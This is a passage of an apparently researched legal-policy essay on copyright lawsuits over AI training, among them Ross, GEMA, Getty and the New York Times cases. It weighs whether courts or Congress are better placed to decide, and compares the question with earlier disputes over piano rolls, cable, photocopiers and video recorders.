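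On fair use, the court accepted that training a program is "arguably" a slightly different use from showing headnotes to lawyers. But training was an intermediate step towards a product that did what Westlaw does, and the judges looked at the purpose of that product. They called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI* (2026). Under this approach, the analysis of a chatbot would depend on what the chatbot is for. A developer that trained on a newspaper's archive would be in much the same position as Ross if it did so to sell a news service, but not if it did so to build a coding assistant.

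The court's treatment of licensing is the part most likely to matter for generative AI. Mills reports that the judges saw a fast-growing market in licences to train AI on headnotes. Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on them, and the court did not think the lack of licences to other companies proved there was no market. This conflicts with the approach of Alsup and Chhabria, who gave no weight to lost training fees. It also helps the rights holder in a way Chhabria warned about, since a publisher can create evidence of a market by using its own archive.

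Montgomery-Reeves summed up the holding by saying that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". Whether lost licensing fees would have been enough to defeat fair use without that competition remains an open question, so Mills's headline goes too far in presenting an emerging licensing market as enough. The opinion also notes that Ross's product "was not a generative AI" and returned only existing text. Ross had stopped contesting some points that another developer might fight, including whether LegalEase had copied headnotes at all.

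Lawyers expect other parties to test the decision's reach "almost immediately" in the generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan's (2026) post for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, is titled *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court over merger, the doctrine that leaves wording unprotected when there are only a few ways to express an idea. If a headnote has to state a point of law accurately and briefly, there may not be many ways to write it.

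The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, but not those in California or New York, where most of the large generative AI cases are. Ross asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider the decision. The clerk gave the company until 3 November to file (PayAuthors, *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026), and Ross argued in its petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (quoted in Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December. Ross's lawyers now plan to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (Faisal, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, 2026). The Supreme Court grants few such requests and usually takes months to decide.

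### The New York cases

A group of authors including George R. R. Martin and John Grisham sued OpenAI in September 2023, three months before The New York Times did. Judge Sidney Stein has so far decided only which claims in the two cases can proceed. In April 2025 he let the publishers' main copyright claims proceed and refused to dismiss claims over older training as filed too late. In October 2025 he refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe. He thought a jury could find one output, a detailed summary of a Martin novel, substantially similar to the book even though it was not copied verbatim. He expressly left fair use for later.

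The parties put that question to Stein in September 2026, when they moved for summary judgment. Much of the evidence about chat logs and extraction tests comes from these motions. OpenAI filed its opposition to the publishers' motion in October, and Stein has apparently not yet ruled.

The San Francisco and Third Circuit decisions are only persuasive for the New York judge, but on licensing he has to follow his own appeals court, the Second Circuit. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), that court tried to avoid the circularity problem by counting lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". This test makes it important that publishers have sold AI companies access to their articles, a fact neither side can easily dispute. The publishers can say that these deals prove a market for training data, while the Department of Justice thinks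 such sales could continue even if training were free.

The publishers have held back their output claims against OpenAI, so Stein may also have to rule on training before he rules on verbatim output. He would then judge how training affects the publishers' market without having decided how often ChatGPT gives readers the publishers' articles.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

Two European courts ruled within a week in November 2025 on whether AI models contain copies of copyrighted works, and their answers look contradictory. A court in Munich found copies of song lyrics in OpenAI's models. The High Court in London found no copies of Getty Images' photographs in Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator.

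In the Munich case, GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had produced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what they ask ChatGPT to write. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and concluded that the models had memorized the songs, because the matches were too long and complex to be a coincidence. European law covers reproduction "in any form", so it did not matter to the judges that the lyrics existed in the models only as numbers expressing probabilities.

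OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble and analyse a dataset. It did not think the exception covers memorized lyrics, because a song stored in a finished model no longer serves analysis and may deprive the songwriter of income. The judges also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because it had chosen the training data and the users' prompts were simple. The ruling was open to appeal.

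Under the Munich court's reasoning, a model's weights can contain an infringing copy of song lyrics, so a filter that stops users from seeing the lyrics would not remove the infringement. The developer would have to keep the lyrics out of the training data, retrain the model until its weights no longer contain them, or buy a licence.

Getty's claim was much broader when it brought its London case in January 2023. At the trial in June 2025, it dropped its allegation about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim over outputs, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Its remaining copyright claim was about imports. British law forbids bringing an "infringing copy" into the country for business, and Getty argued the model was such a copy because training it in Britain would have infringed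 copyright.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could count as an imported article under the statute. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. They were the product of patterns learned from the images. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over early versions of the model that sometimes reproduced its watermarks. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question.

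These rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich judges had outputs that matched the songs, while Getty did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion had stored its photographs. Some image models do memorize training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues recovered about a hundred near-copies from an early version of Stable Diffusion, after searching for the images most often duplicated in its dataset. A claimant with such evidence might have done better in London. In San Francisco, Alsup assumed that the model held copies of the plaintiffs' books but still found the training to be fair use, because no copied text had reached users.

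A case at the Court of Justice of the European Union could settle part of the issue for all member states. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. In April 2025 the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether such a summary makes the article available to the public, whether training a chatbot involves reproduction, whether the text and data mining exception covers that training, and whether the provider is responsible when a user's prompt produces protected text. The Court apparently has not yet answered. Its interpretation of the exception would bind German courts too, so it could undo a central part of the Munich ruling or extend it across the Union.

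### How long the cases have taken

Alsup ruled fastest, ten months after the authors filed their complaint. GEMA waited one year for its judgment, the plaintiffs before Chhabria almost two, and Getty almost three. The authors suing in New York have been waiting more than three years for a decision on fair use. Ross waited nearly five years for the trial judge's final view and more than six for its appeal to end. By then, the company had been closed for over five years.

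| Case | Filed | Decided | Question decided | Question left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | May 2020 | February 2025; affirmed September 2026 | Copying headnotes to train a competing search engine is not fair use | How the reasoning applies to generative AI |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | January 2023 | November 2025 | Weights that store no images are not an infringing copy under British import rules | Whether training in Britain infringes; appeal allowed on the import question |
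| *Kadrey v. Meta* | July 2023 | June 2025 | Training was fair use on these authors' evidence | Whether proof of market dilution would change the result; whether Meta distributed pirated books |
| Authors and The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | September and December 2023 | Fair use apparently still undecided | The main claims may proceed | Whether training is fair use; liability for outputs |
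| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | June 2025 | Training on books is fair use; keeping a pirated library is not | Liability when a product repeats protected text |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | November 2024 | November 2025 | Memorized lyrics in a model are copies, and the mining exception does not cover them | Whether training infringes when the model memorizes nothing |
| *Like Company v. Google* | Referred April 2025 | Apparently pending | None | How EU law treats training and chatbot answers |

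## Are courts equipped to make this choice?

American courts are deciding who may train on copyrighted work largely because rights holders sued and Congress has not acted. At a roundtable that Axios (2026) held in March, people from the creative and technology industries said policymakers were leaving the hardest copyright questions about AI to judges. Danielle Coffey, who heads the publishers' trade group News/Media Alliance, thought this was partly unavoidable because fair use is "case by case, fact specific".

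Other groups want courts to decide. In September 2023, library associations, technology trade groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, wrote to Congress to oppose new copyright restrictions on AI. The Association of Research Libraries, which signed the letter, called courts "the proper forum" for deciding whether a use of AI is fair. Two months earlier, the Library Copyright Alliance had objected to policymakers' calls for new licensing regimes in *US Copyright Act Can Address AI without Amendment* (2023). These groups also believe that training is generally fair use, so they trust judges partly because they expect to win. But several of their reasons for preferring courts would still apply if they lost.

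Those reasons concern institutional competence, meaning how well a body's procedures, information and incentives suit it to a given decision.

### The job Congress gave to judges

Congress left the courts to develop the fair use doctrine. The U.S. House of Representatives committee that considered the 1976 Copyright Act observed that courts had ruled on fair use repeatedly and that "no real definition of the concept has ever emerged". The committee did not try to supply one, because it thought the variety of possible situations ruled out exact rules and that "the courts must be free to adapt the doctrine to particular situations". A judge who applies the four fair use factors to a language model is doing what the committee expected, although none of its members could have had this technology in mind.

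The committee also intended section 107 only to restate the doctrine that judges had already developed, "not to change, narrow, or enlarge it in any way". Its examples were small uses, such as a critic quoting a passage or a library replacing part of a damaged copy. Whether an industry must pay for its main raw material is a much bigger decision, even if section 107's wording covers it.

Congress has dealt with some new ways of copying itself rather than leaving them to judges. The 1976 Act has detailed provisions on library photocopying and a compulsory licence for recordings of songs. For classroom photocopying, the subcommittee's chairman, Robert Kastenmeier, urged educators and publishers in 1975 to negotiate limits themselves. By March 1976 they had agreed on numerical limits. A teacher could hand out, for instance, a complete poem of less than 250 words, or a prose excerpt of up to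 1,000 words or 10% of the work, whichever was less. The committee printed the guidelines in its report as a reasonable minimum of what fair use allowed. Associations of university professors and law schools complained that the guidelines were too restrictive for higher education. The committee had no guidelines on taping television programmes for classes, and asked the interested groups to keep talking.

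The history therefore shows that judges are not usurping a legislative decision, but it gives little reason to think they will decide well. Congress can take the decision back at any time, and in 1976 it kept parts of that decision for itself.

### What a lawsuit can find out

In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. Much of what the public knows about AI training came out in litigation, including the scale of Anthropic's pirated library, Meta's abandoned attempt to buy licences and the size of OpenAI's stored sets of conversations. A company that answers a government consultation can choose what to mention, but a company that withholds evidence in court risks the kind of penalty that the news publishers are now seeking against OpenAI.

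Discovery has been slow, though. The news publishers waited about twenty months for a reasonably clean set of chat logs, and some of the results remain secret.

A more basic limit is that discovery is best at establishing what a particular company did. The choice between developers and rights holders also depends on how whole markets will respond, which no party's documents can show. According to Bruni, the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* submitted a report on market harm by the economist Daniel Spulber, which the court found insufficient. American judges can appoint their own experts but rarely do. The first serious judicial discussion of whether AI will flood the market for books therefore rested on the evidence that lawyers for thirteen authors had put in the record.

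Bruni thinks AI makes the judge's task harder than earlier technologies did. With Napster's file sharing or Google's book search, a judge could look at what the product delivered and see whether it replaced the original. A language model may produce a near-copy for one user and something entirely new for the next, so the judge has to predict whether its output will replace the original. Bruni thinks courts should use economic evidence where it exists but leave national competitiveness, the AI arms race and long-term effects on jobs to Congress. She also cites the law professor Amanda Levendowski Tepski, who found that judges often lack technical fluency and fall back on analogies. Alsup's schoolchildren are one example. The U.S. Department of Justice has since offered the New York court another, the teenage Joan Didion typing out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. Both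 analogies hold only if the law should treat a company's copying of millions of books like one person's study of a few, which is the question in dispute.

EFF accepts that judges cannot foresee a technology's effects, and concludes that they should not change the doctrine. EFF (2026) compares the fear of AI with Hollywood's campaign against the video recorder in the 1980s, and argues that "courts should be reluctant to decide in advance" which tools foster creativity. It has opposed the market dilution theory in briefs in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers, and *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a group of cases.

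This is sensible advice about speculation, but it is not neutral between the parties, because a court that declines to make a forecast still decides who bears the risk. If a judge disregards dilution because nobody can measure it yet, developers train for free while the evidence comes in, whereas if the judge presumes dilution, authors collect fees for a harm that may never happen. Since the defendant has the burden of proving fair use, uncertainty should arguably count against the developer.

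### Narrow rulings and written reasons

Courts can at least decide a little at a time. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a case about Google's copying of computer code for its Android phones, the Supreme Court said that because technology was changing so quickly, it should "not answer more than is necessary" to resolve the dispute. Lee (2025) quoted that passage to a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 and advised Congress to wait while the courts worked through the AI cases.

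An error in a narrow ruling does limited harm. If Alsup is wrong about dilution, his opinion binds almost nobody, and an appeals court can compare it with Chhabria's. If Congress had passed a statute that same month, it would have had to choose one view for the whole country before anyone had tested either.

Lee complained that the two judges had not been narrow enough. He described Chhabria's remarks on dilution and Alsup's on pirated books as dicta, meaning statements the court did not need to make. The term fits Chhabria's remarks, since he ruled for Meta despite his dilution theory, but it fits Alsup's less well, because his view of the pirated library led Anthropic to settle.

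Courts also cannot correct a mistake until someone brings the next case. Alsup cannot reopen *Bartz* if new figures on book sales appear, whereas a legislature can amend a statute without waiting for a plaintiff. Even when a court does correct a mistake, it may be too late for the company that needed the correction, as it would have been for Ross.

Judges also have to give reasons for their decisions. The legal philosopher Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, defined adjudication as a process in which the affected people take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who must decide on that basis. He thought this gave courts "a burden of rationality not borne by any other form of social ordering". A farmer who trades potatoes for onions doesn't have to defend the trade on general grounds, and a vote prevails simply because it has a majority. But if a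 court gave no reasons for its judgment, the parties' arguments would be pointless.

Published reasons make rulings useful to people outside the case. Bibas changed his mind about Ross and explained why, which gave the appeals court and later litigants specific reasoning to challenge. A developer reading *Bartz* can see that buying the books and filtering the outputs helped Anthropic. But judges can give only reasons that the law recognises. A judge who thought developers should pay authors 2% of their revenue would find no fair use factor that allowed such an order.

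### When politics arrives in a brief

Federal judges serve for life and may not discuss a pending case privately with one side. Anyone who wants a particular ruling has to argue for it in filings that the other side can read and answer. The *Statement of Interest* that the Department of Justice filed in New York on 1 September 2026 is a good test of how much protection these rules give.

A federal statute allows the Department to state the government's interest in any pending suit without the judge's permission. The Department began its statement with industrial policy, citing the President's aim of "global AI dominance" and warning that rules which hold back American AI companies threaten national security and help foreign adversaries. It described licence fees as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". It also praised a writer who had used a language model to criticise the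 Times over its reporting on data centres and water, although the Times is a plaintiff in the case.

Politics can still enter a court case, because an industry that has won over the administration can have the government argue its position to the judge. But the Department had to make its argument publicly and sign it, and Judge Stein may reject all of it. The Department argued that the Copyright Office's view of market dilution deserves no deference, and the Department's own view deserves none either. The administration had more power over the Copyright Office than over a federal judge, whom no president can dismiss over a ruling. It dismissed the Office's head in May 2025, a day after the Office released its report on AI training. She is challenging her removal.

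The statement shows a weakness in how courts handle evidence about policy. The Department asserted that requiring payment would at least slow innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage, but it took no position on whether a licensing system was financially or practically feasible. It offered no witness for the publishers to question. Stein therefore cannot easily test this claim about national security, and he may not feel free to ignore it.

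The Department's argument about which institution should change copyright law also favours developers. The Department told Stein that a wholesale rewriting of copyright is "best left to the People and their elected representatives". Six months earlier, the White House had suggested that Congress leave open the question of when developers need a licence, and only monitor how the law developed. If the court and Congress both followed this advice, neither would consider whether the existing rule suits the new technology. Developers would then win if, as the Department believes, that rule already permits training.

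### Fuller's spider web

Fuller admired adjudication but thought some tasks unsuited to it, however able the judge. He called these tasks polycentric, or many-centred. In one of his examples, a Mrs Timken left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the lawyers cannot sensibly argue about one painting at a time. Fuller compared such a problem to a spider web, where a pull on one strand shifts the tension everywhere. A pull twice as hard may snap a weak strand and produce a different pattern of tension.

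The price of training data has this structure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newspaper sues a small developer and a court has to set an annual fee for using the newspaper's archive. The developer can spend $12 million a year on data. It already pays a book publisher $6 million and a programming forum $3 million, and it cannot sell its product without the news archive.

| Fee for the archive | What the developer does | Who loses income |
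| --- | --- | --- |
| $3 million | Buys all three | Nobody |
| $5 million | Drops the forum | The forum |
| $7 million | Drops the book publisher | The book publisher |
| $13 million | Closes | The forum and the book publisher, while the newspaper collects nothing |

Neither the forum nor the book publisher is a party to the suit. Which of them the court needs to hear from depends on the fee, which it has not chosen yet. Fuller thought this was a more fundamental problem than the number of people affected. A court could perhaps hear from a thousand people, but it cannot know which people to hear from until it has decided.

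Fuller thought courts could still decide some complicated disputes. He considered polycentricity a matter of degree and found elements of it in almost everything courts do. For example, if a judge holds a railway negligent for having no underpass at one crossing, the ruling may apply to every similar crossing on the line, and more people could die building all those underpasses than would die if the crossings had only warning signs. Fuller wrote that courts can handle such complications if judges interpret precedents liberally and reformulate them as unforeseen problems appear. Fair use precedents are about as flexible as any in American law.

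Courts in the AI cases also have a simpler task than setting a price. A fair use ruling determines who holds the entitlement, and the parties can then bargain. Fuller thought only managerial direction and contract were suitable for strongly polycentric problems, and a vote in Congress is neither. His argument therefore supports a licensing market or an agency that can set and adjust fees. It supports legislation only to the extent that a statute creates one of these.

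A court can rule that developers need permission and leave the parties to set prices by contract. This may work well enough for a newspaper with a large archive. But contract also fails for millions of scattered authors, because negotiating each licence costs more than the licence is worth, and a fair use ruling cannot provide the management that Fuller had in mind.

Judges do set prices in some settings. For decades, federal judges in Manhattan have resolved disputes over the fees that ASCAP and BMI, two large music licensing organisations, charge broadcasters and other users. The judges act under antitrust decrees, the parties are well organised, and a long record of earlier deals provides comparisons. None of this exists yet for AI training, although licences between publishers and developers are beginning to provide comparisons.

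Without such a system, the outcome tends to be all or nothing. The developer pays nothing if the use is fair, but if it is not, the owner of a work registered in time can choose statutory damages, which normally run from $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works that the publishers are asserting at 10.8 million. If each qualified for a separate award, the minimum would be $8.1 billion and the maximum about $1.6 trillion. Many would probably not qualify, but the statutory range is still useless as a guide to what an article is worth for training, because Congress designed it to deter and punish infringement rather than to set fees.

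### People who are not in the courtroom

The parties to the largest cases can afford teams of experts, but many other people have a stake in the result and no right to be heard in the lawsuit. If a court holds that a model's weights contain copies of books, the ruling could affect a student who downloads Llama, a small company that builds on it and the volunteers who host it. It would also matter to a poet whose work Meta used but who has never spoken to a lawyer.

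The cost of litigation also determines which questions courts answer. EFF warns that AI companies may settle or buy licences to avoid the risk of a trial, and that these private deals will entrench the best-funded companies at the expense of small developers, researchers and non-profits. *Bartz* partly supports this warning. Anthropic could afford to settle, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning, but a start-up facing the same ruling would probably have gone bankrupt.

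Class actions are the best remedy for small claims. A few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position, and the lawyers take their fee from the proceeds. The *Bartz* settlement provided roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million works, and most of the authors had no part in starting the case. But the class covered only books registered with the Copyright Office in time, which excluded many self-published and foreign writers. The settlement also paid for past downloads and set no terms for future training. Class settlements that try to do more can fail, as Google's settlement with authors over book scanning did.

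Members of a class must also have enough in common. Everyone whose book Anthropic pirated had much the same complaint, but the harm from market dilution would vary from author to author. Market dilution claims are therefore likely to be harder to bring as a class action, though they might help struggling authors most, and these authors are the least able to sue alone.

**Amicus ("friend of the court") briefs** let outsiders argue a point without joining the case. Rijo reports that OpenAI quoted 20 briefs in support of fair use, including the government's, and that several attack market dilution. Such briefs can alert a judge to consequences that the parties have no reason to mention. But an amicus cannot demand documents, question witnesses, block a settlement or appeal, and it can respond only to arguments it anticipates. The Justice Department complained that Chhabria adopted his dilution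 theory without "the benefit of briefing". If the parties barely discussed the theory, outsiders had little warning that it would matter.

Writing a good brief takes expertise and money, so the people outside a case who get heard tend to be those with an organisation behind them. The Library Copyright Alliance filed a brief in the *Ross* appeal, but even libraries are only weakly represented this way. In Techdirt's *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook* (2026), Katherine Klosek of the Association of Research Libraries expects courts to treat AI research at universities at least as favourably as they treated Meta and Anthropic. She may well be right, but she has to infer the libraries' rights from lawsuits between authors and large companies.

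**Consolidation** puts related cases before one judge. In April 2025, a panel of federal judges sent several authors' suits from California to New York to join those before Stein. The parties could argue over the chat logs once instead of in every case, and they will not get contradictory pretrial rulings from different judges. But consolidation does not give people who have not sued a say, and it does not cover the separate cases against Meta, Anthropic and other developers. It also makes a mistake more harmful, because one judge's view of fair use will affect all the plaintiffs in the group.

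### Harm without copied sentences

Even a perfectly representative lawsuit might address the wrong injury. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made this argument in *Generative AI's end-run around copyright won't be resolved by the courts*, shortly after The New York Times sued OpenAI. The complaint included many articles that ChatGPT had reproduced nearly verbatim, which lawyers considered its best evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it highly implausible that many people would get around a paywall by extracting articles from a chatbot paragraph by paragraph, since there are easier ways.

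Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about ordinary questions. Their example is a question whose answer comes from a 2020 investigation by Kashmir Hill, a Times reporter. ChatGPT paraphrases her findings, and the user probably never learns that she discovered them. A developer could filter out every copied sentence and still offer answers like this one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore feared a "pyrrhic victory" in which the Times won its claim about outputs but lost its claim about training. Developers would fix their filters, and policymakers would think the problem was solved.

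The litigation has turned out differently in one respect. The *Bartz* plaintiffs made no claim about outputs, and the publishers in New York have held back their output claims against OpenAI. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that in October 2026 the news organisations asked Stein not to rule that training on their articles is fair use. Judges are therefore facing the question that Narayanan and Kapoor considered central. The chat logs also support their doubt that people commonly use chatbots to read whole articles, subject to the reservations about OpenAI's sample.

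But a win on training would protect Hill's work only indirectly. Her findings are facts, so a developer without a licence from the Times could train on other outlets' summaries of her investigation, and its chatbot would give much the same answer. Chhabria's dilution theory comes closest to covering this kind of loss, which is why EFF and the Justice Department object to it.

Whether the law should prevent such a loss is debatable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a magazine may summarise the week's news from other publications. They think AI companies differ because they summarise automatically, on a vastly greater scale and with far more market power than the people whose work they use. Those differences are reasons for a new rule, but a judge bound by the distinction between facts and expression has little room to write one. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the answer may lie outside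 copyright law. Their argument is strongest for news and reference works, where readers mainly want the information. It is weaker for novels, because their readers want the author's own telling, which copyright already protects.

### Compared with what?

These difficulties alone do not show that Congress should decide. In *Imperfect Alternatives*, the legal scholar Neil Komesar argued that making policy requires choosing both a social goal and the institution that will pursue it: the market, the political process or the courts. He warned that all three are large, complex and imperfect, so a defect in one is not a reason to choose another until someone has compared how they would handle the same problem.

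Komesar compares institutions by who takes part in them. As Shaffer (2013) summarises it, markets favour people with better information, politics favours organised groups, and courts are expensive to use. An author with $3,000 at stake will not pay for a federal lawsuit or a lobbyist. But a class action gives a lawyer a reason to find half a million people like her and pursue their claims together. Congress has no equivalent, so courts may serve her better, provided she registered her book. Users of AI products fare worse in court. They would pay part of the licence fees through higher prices, but they have no claim to bring, and they depend on developers whose interests only partly match their own.

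Some objections to courts are similarly weakened because they also apply to Congress, which would have to guess how AI will affect the market for books. But Congress could commission research first and revise the law later. According to Bruni, Lee argued in earlier work that Congress is better equipped than courts to make predictions about technology. Lee still told the Senate to wait, which is compatible with his earlier argument because Congress could be better equipped to decide and still act too early.

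A judge deciding a fair use motion cannot set a fee schedule, create an organisation to collect and distribute royalties, or require every developer to report what it trained on. A legislature can do all three, or give an agency the power to do so. If developers should be allowed to train but have to pay millions of owners, courts could achieve that only piecemeal, through damages and settlements with the owners who sue.

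## Who settled the rules for earlier copying technologies?

Since the 1880s, American courts and Congress have repeatedly faced the question of how to divide rights between copyright holders and the developers of new technologies. Player pianos, cable television, photocopiers, video recorders, websites and a book-scanning project each used copyrighted works in a way that Congress had not anticipated when it wrote the law then in force. In each dispute a court ruled first, and sometimes Congress never acted.

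### Piano rolls

A player piano plays itself from a roll of perforated paper. In 1902 Americans had at least 70,000 of these instruments, and manufacturers made more than a million rolls. A federal court in Massachusetts had ruled in 1888 that a roll did not infringe the copyright in the song, so manufacturers could use composers' music without paying them.

The Aeolian Company's predecessor had bought licences from songwriters since 1882, although no court had required it to, according to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018). Its reasons remain unclear. In 1902 Aeolian signed contracts with many of the large music publishers, agreeing to pay for a test case in return for the right to make rolls of their music if a court ever recognised such a right. By 1906 it had spent $50,000 on lawyers, more than $1.2 million in today's money.

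The test case, *White-Smith Music Pub. Co. v. Apollo Co*, failed in the U.S. Supreme Court in February 1908. The Court held that a copy of a musical composition was "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". It reasoned that even skilled makers of piano rolls could not read a roll as music, so a roll was part of a machine and not a copy. The Court accepted that manufacturers might be using music they had not paid for, but thought this was a matter for the legislature. Justice Holmes concurred because of earlier decisions, but thought anything that mechanically reproduces a tune ought to count as a copy, by a new statute if necessary.

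Congress had been waiting for this ruling. Harry Henn's study in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960) describes hearings in 1906 at which the composers John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert complained that manufacturers were using their work without paying. The committees then postponed a decision, and resumed hearings a month after the Court ruled. Most members wanted to give composers a right over recordings. But Aeolian's rivals feared that a full right to refuse would let Aeolian control the whole business, because it already held the contracts. The chairman of the Senate committee suggested that the industries try to agree on a bill. Songwriters, piano makers and record companies settled on a flat royalty of two cents, although the record companies thought that was too much for cheap records.

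The President signed the new Copyright Act in March 1909, just over a year after the ruling. The Act let composers refuse to let anyone record a song. But once they had allowed one recording, anyone else could make another by paying two cents a copy, then about 5% of the manufacturer's price. This gave composers an income and kept the music available to Aeolian's competitors.

The weak point was the price, which Congress had written into the statute. It stayed at two cents until 1978, when it rose to 2.75 cents, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Mechanical License Royalty Rates*. By then, consumer prices had risen about sixfold since 1913. Marybeth Peters, then head of the Copyright Office, noted in *Statement of Marybeth Peters* that the two cents also capped private deals, since nobody would pay more than the statute required. The licensing system built on the 1909 Act was still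 causing trouble in the streaming era, when the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and the Music Marketplace* compared it to trying "to deliver bits and bytes through a Victrola".

### Cable television

Cable television started as a way to get a picture in hilly country. In two West Virginia towns, a company called Fortnightly put antennas on the hills and picked up five stations from cities 52 to 82 miles away. It sent the signals by wire to homes that paid up to $5 a month. United Artists, which had licensed its films to the stations but not to Fortnightly, sued and won in two lower courts.

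In *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a cable company "performs" the films it carries, because the 1909 Act gave copyright owners control over public performances. The Court held that it does not, reasoning that broadcasters choose programmes and send them out, while a cable company only gives viewers a better antenna. The government's lawyer proposed a compromise that would have excused cable companies within a station's normal range and made them liable beyond it. The Court declined, saying "That job is for Congress."

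Justice Fortas dissented. He wrote that applying the 1909 Act to cable was "like trying to repair a television set with a mallet", and he agreed that only legislation could produce a sensible compromise. But he would have followed an older precedent and held cable companies liable until Congress acted. Both sides of the Court deferred to Congress, but they still had to choose who would hold the entitlement in the meantime.

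Six years later, in *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the exemption to broadcasts imported from stations hundreds of miles away. Programme owners argued that these imports damaged the local market for reruns. The majority answered that working out a better way to pay them was "beyond the competence of this Court". Justice Douglas thought the majority was itself legislating, by excusing cable companies from a statute that he believed plainly covered them.

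Congress began revising the 1909 Act in 1955. In 1967 the House removed the cable provisions from its bill so that another committee could consider them. Congress passed the revised Act in 1976, eight years after *Fortnightly*. The cable companies won both cases, but they still needed the Federal Communications Commission to loosen its restrictions on which distant stations they could carry. In 1971 they agreed to support copyright legislation as part of a deal to loosen those restrictions.

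The 1976 Act made cable companies liable for retransmitting programmes but gave them a compulsory licence. Larger companies pay a percentage of their receipts, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 302 Report* explains, and a panel of royalty judges settles disputes over how to divide the money among film suppliers, sports leagues, religious broadcasters and other claimants. Programme owners gained a payment they could not get in court, and cable companies avoided negotiating over thousands of hours of programmes a week.

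By 1983, Congress was re-examining the licence because cable was no longer a struggling industry (Congressional Research Service, 1983). In 2011, the Copyright Office recommended a structured phase-out (*Copyright Office Releases STELA Section 302 Report*, 2011). It called the part of the licence covering distant stations a "construct of an earlier era" (*Copyright Office Again Recommends Phasing Out Distant Signal License*, Broadcasting & Cable). The cable companies' trade association replied that the licence still worked as Congress had intended.

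The Office supported its view with a good comparison to cable-only channels, which fall outside the licence. Their owners had cleared the rights for more than 500 channels through ordinary contracts. The Office concluded that the compulsory licence had kept a similar market from developing for broadcast stations. Broadcasters doubted this, because a station that depends on local advertising has little reason to buy rights for viewers in another city. Congress has kept the cable licence.

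### The photocopier

Williams & Wilkins, a publisher of medical journals, sued the federal government in 1968 because two government medical libraries were photocopying articles for researchers. One of them, the National Institutes of Health library, filled about 85,000 requests in 1970. The publisher won at first, but the Court of Claims reversed the decision in 1973 by four votes to three. It held that the copying was fair use because the publisher had not proved it was losing subscriptions, and because stopping the copying would harm medical research. The judges added that the problem called for legislation. The Supreme Court split evenly in 1975, which left the ruling in place without creating a national precedent.

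Congress answered the next year in section 108 of the new Act. A library may copy a single article for a reader, but it may not copy systematically or use loans from other libraries as a substitute for a subscription. Negotiators working with a federal commission agreed that a library could request up to five copies a year of articles from the last five years of a given journal.

Libraries kept most of what they had won in court. Publishers got a limit on library copying, and in 1978 the Copyright Clearance Center began selling permission for copying beyond it. When publishers later sued Texaco for photocopying by its scientists, the Center's licences helped their case as evidence that a market for such copying existed. Section 108 was written for paper, however, and in 2017 the Copyright Office published a draft replacement for it.

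### The video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a machine for recording television at home. Sony won at trial and lost on appeal in 1981. Within days, members of Congress introduced bills to legalise home taping. The studios asked instead for a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. Bruni quotes their chief lobbyist, Jack Valenti, who told a House subcommittee in 1982 that the video recorder was to the American film producer "as the Boston Strangler is to the woman home alone".

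The Supreme Court reversed the appeal ruling in January 1984, by five votes to four. The majority held that recording a programme to watch it later is fair use. Because the recorder had substantial lawful uses, Sony was not liable for customers who used it unlawfully. Justice Stevens wrote that the Court should defer to Congress when a new technology changes the market for copyrighted works, and that "it is not our job to apply laws that have not yet been written".

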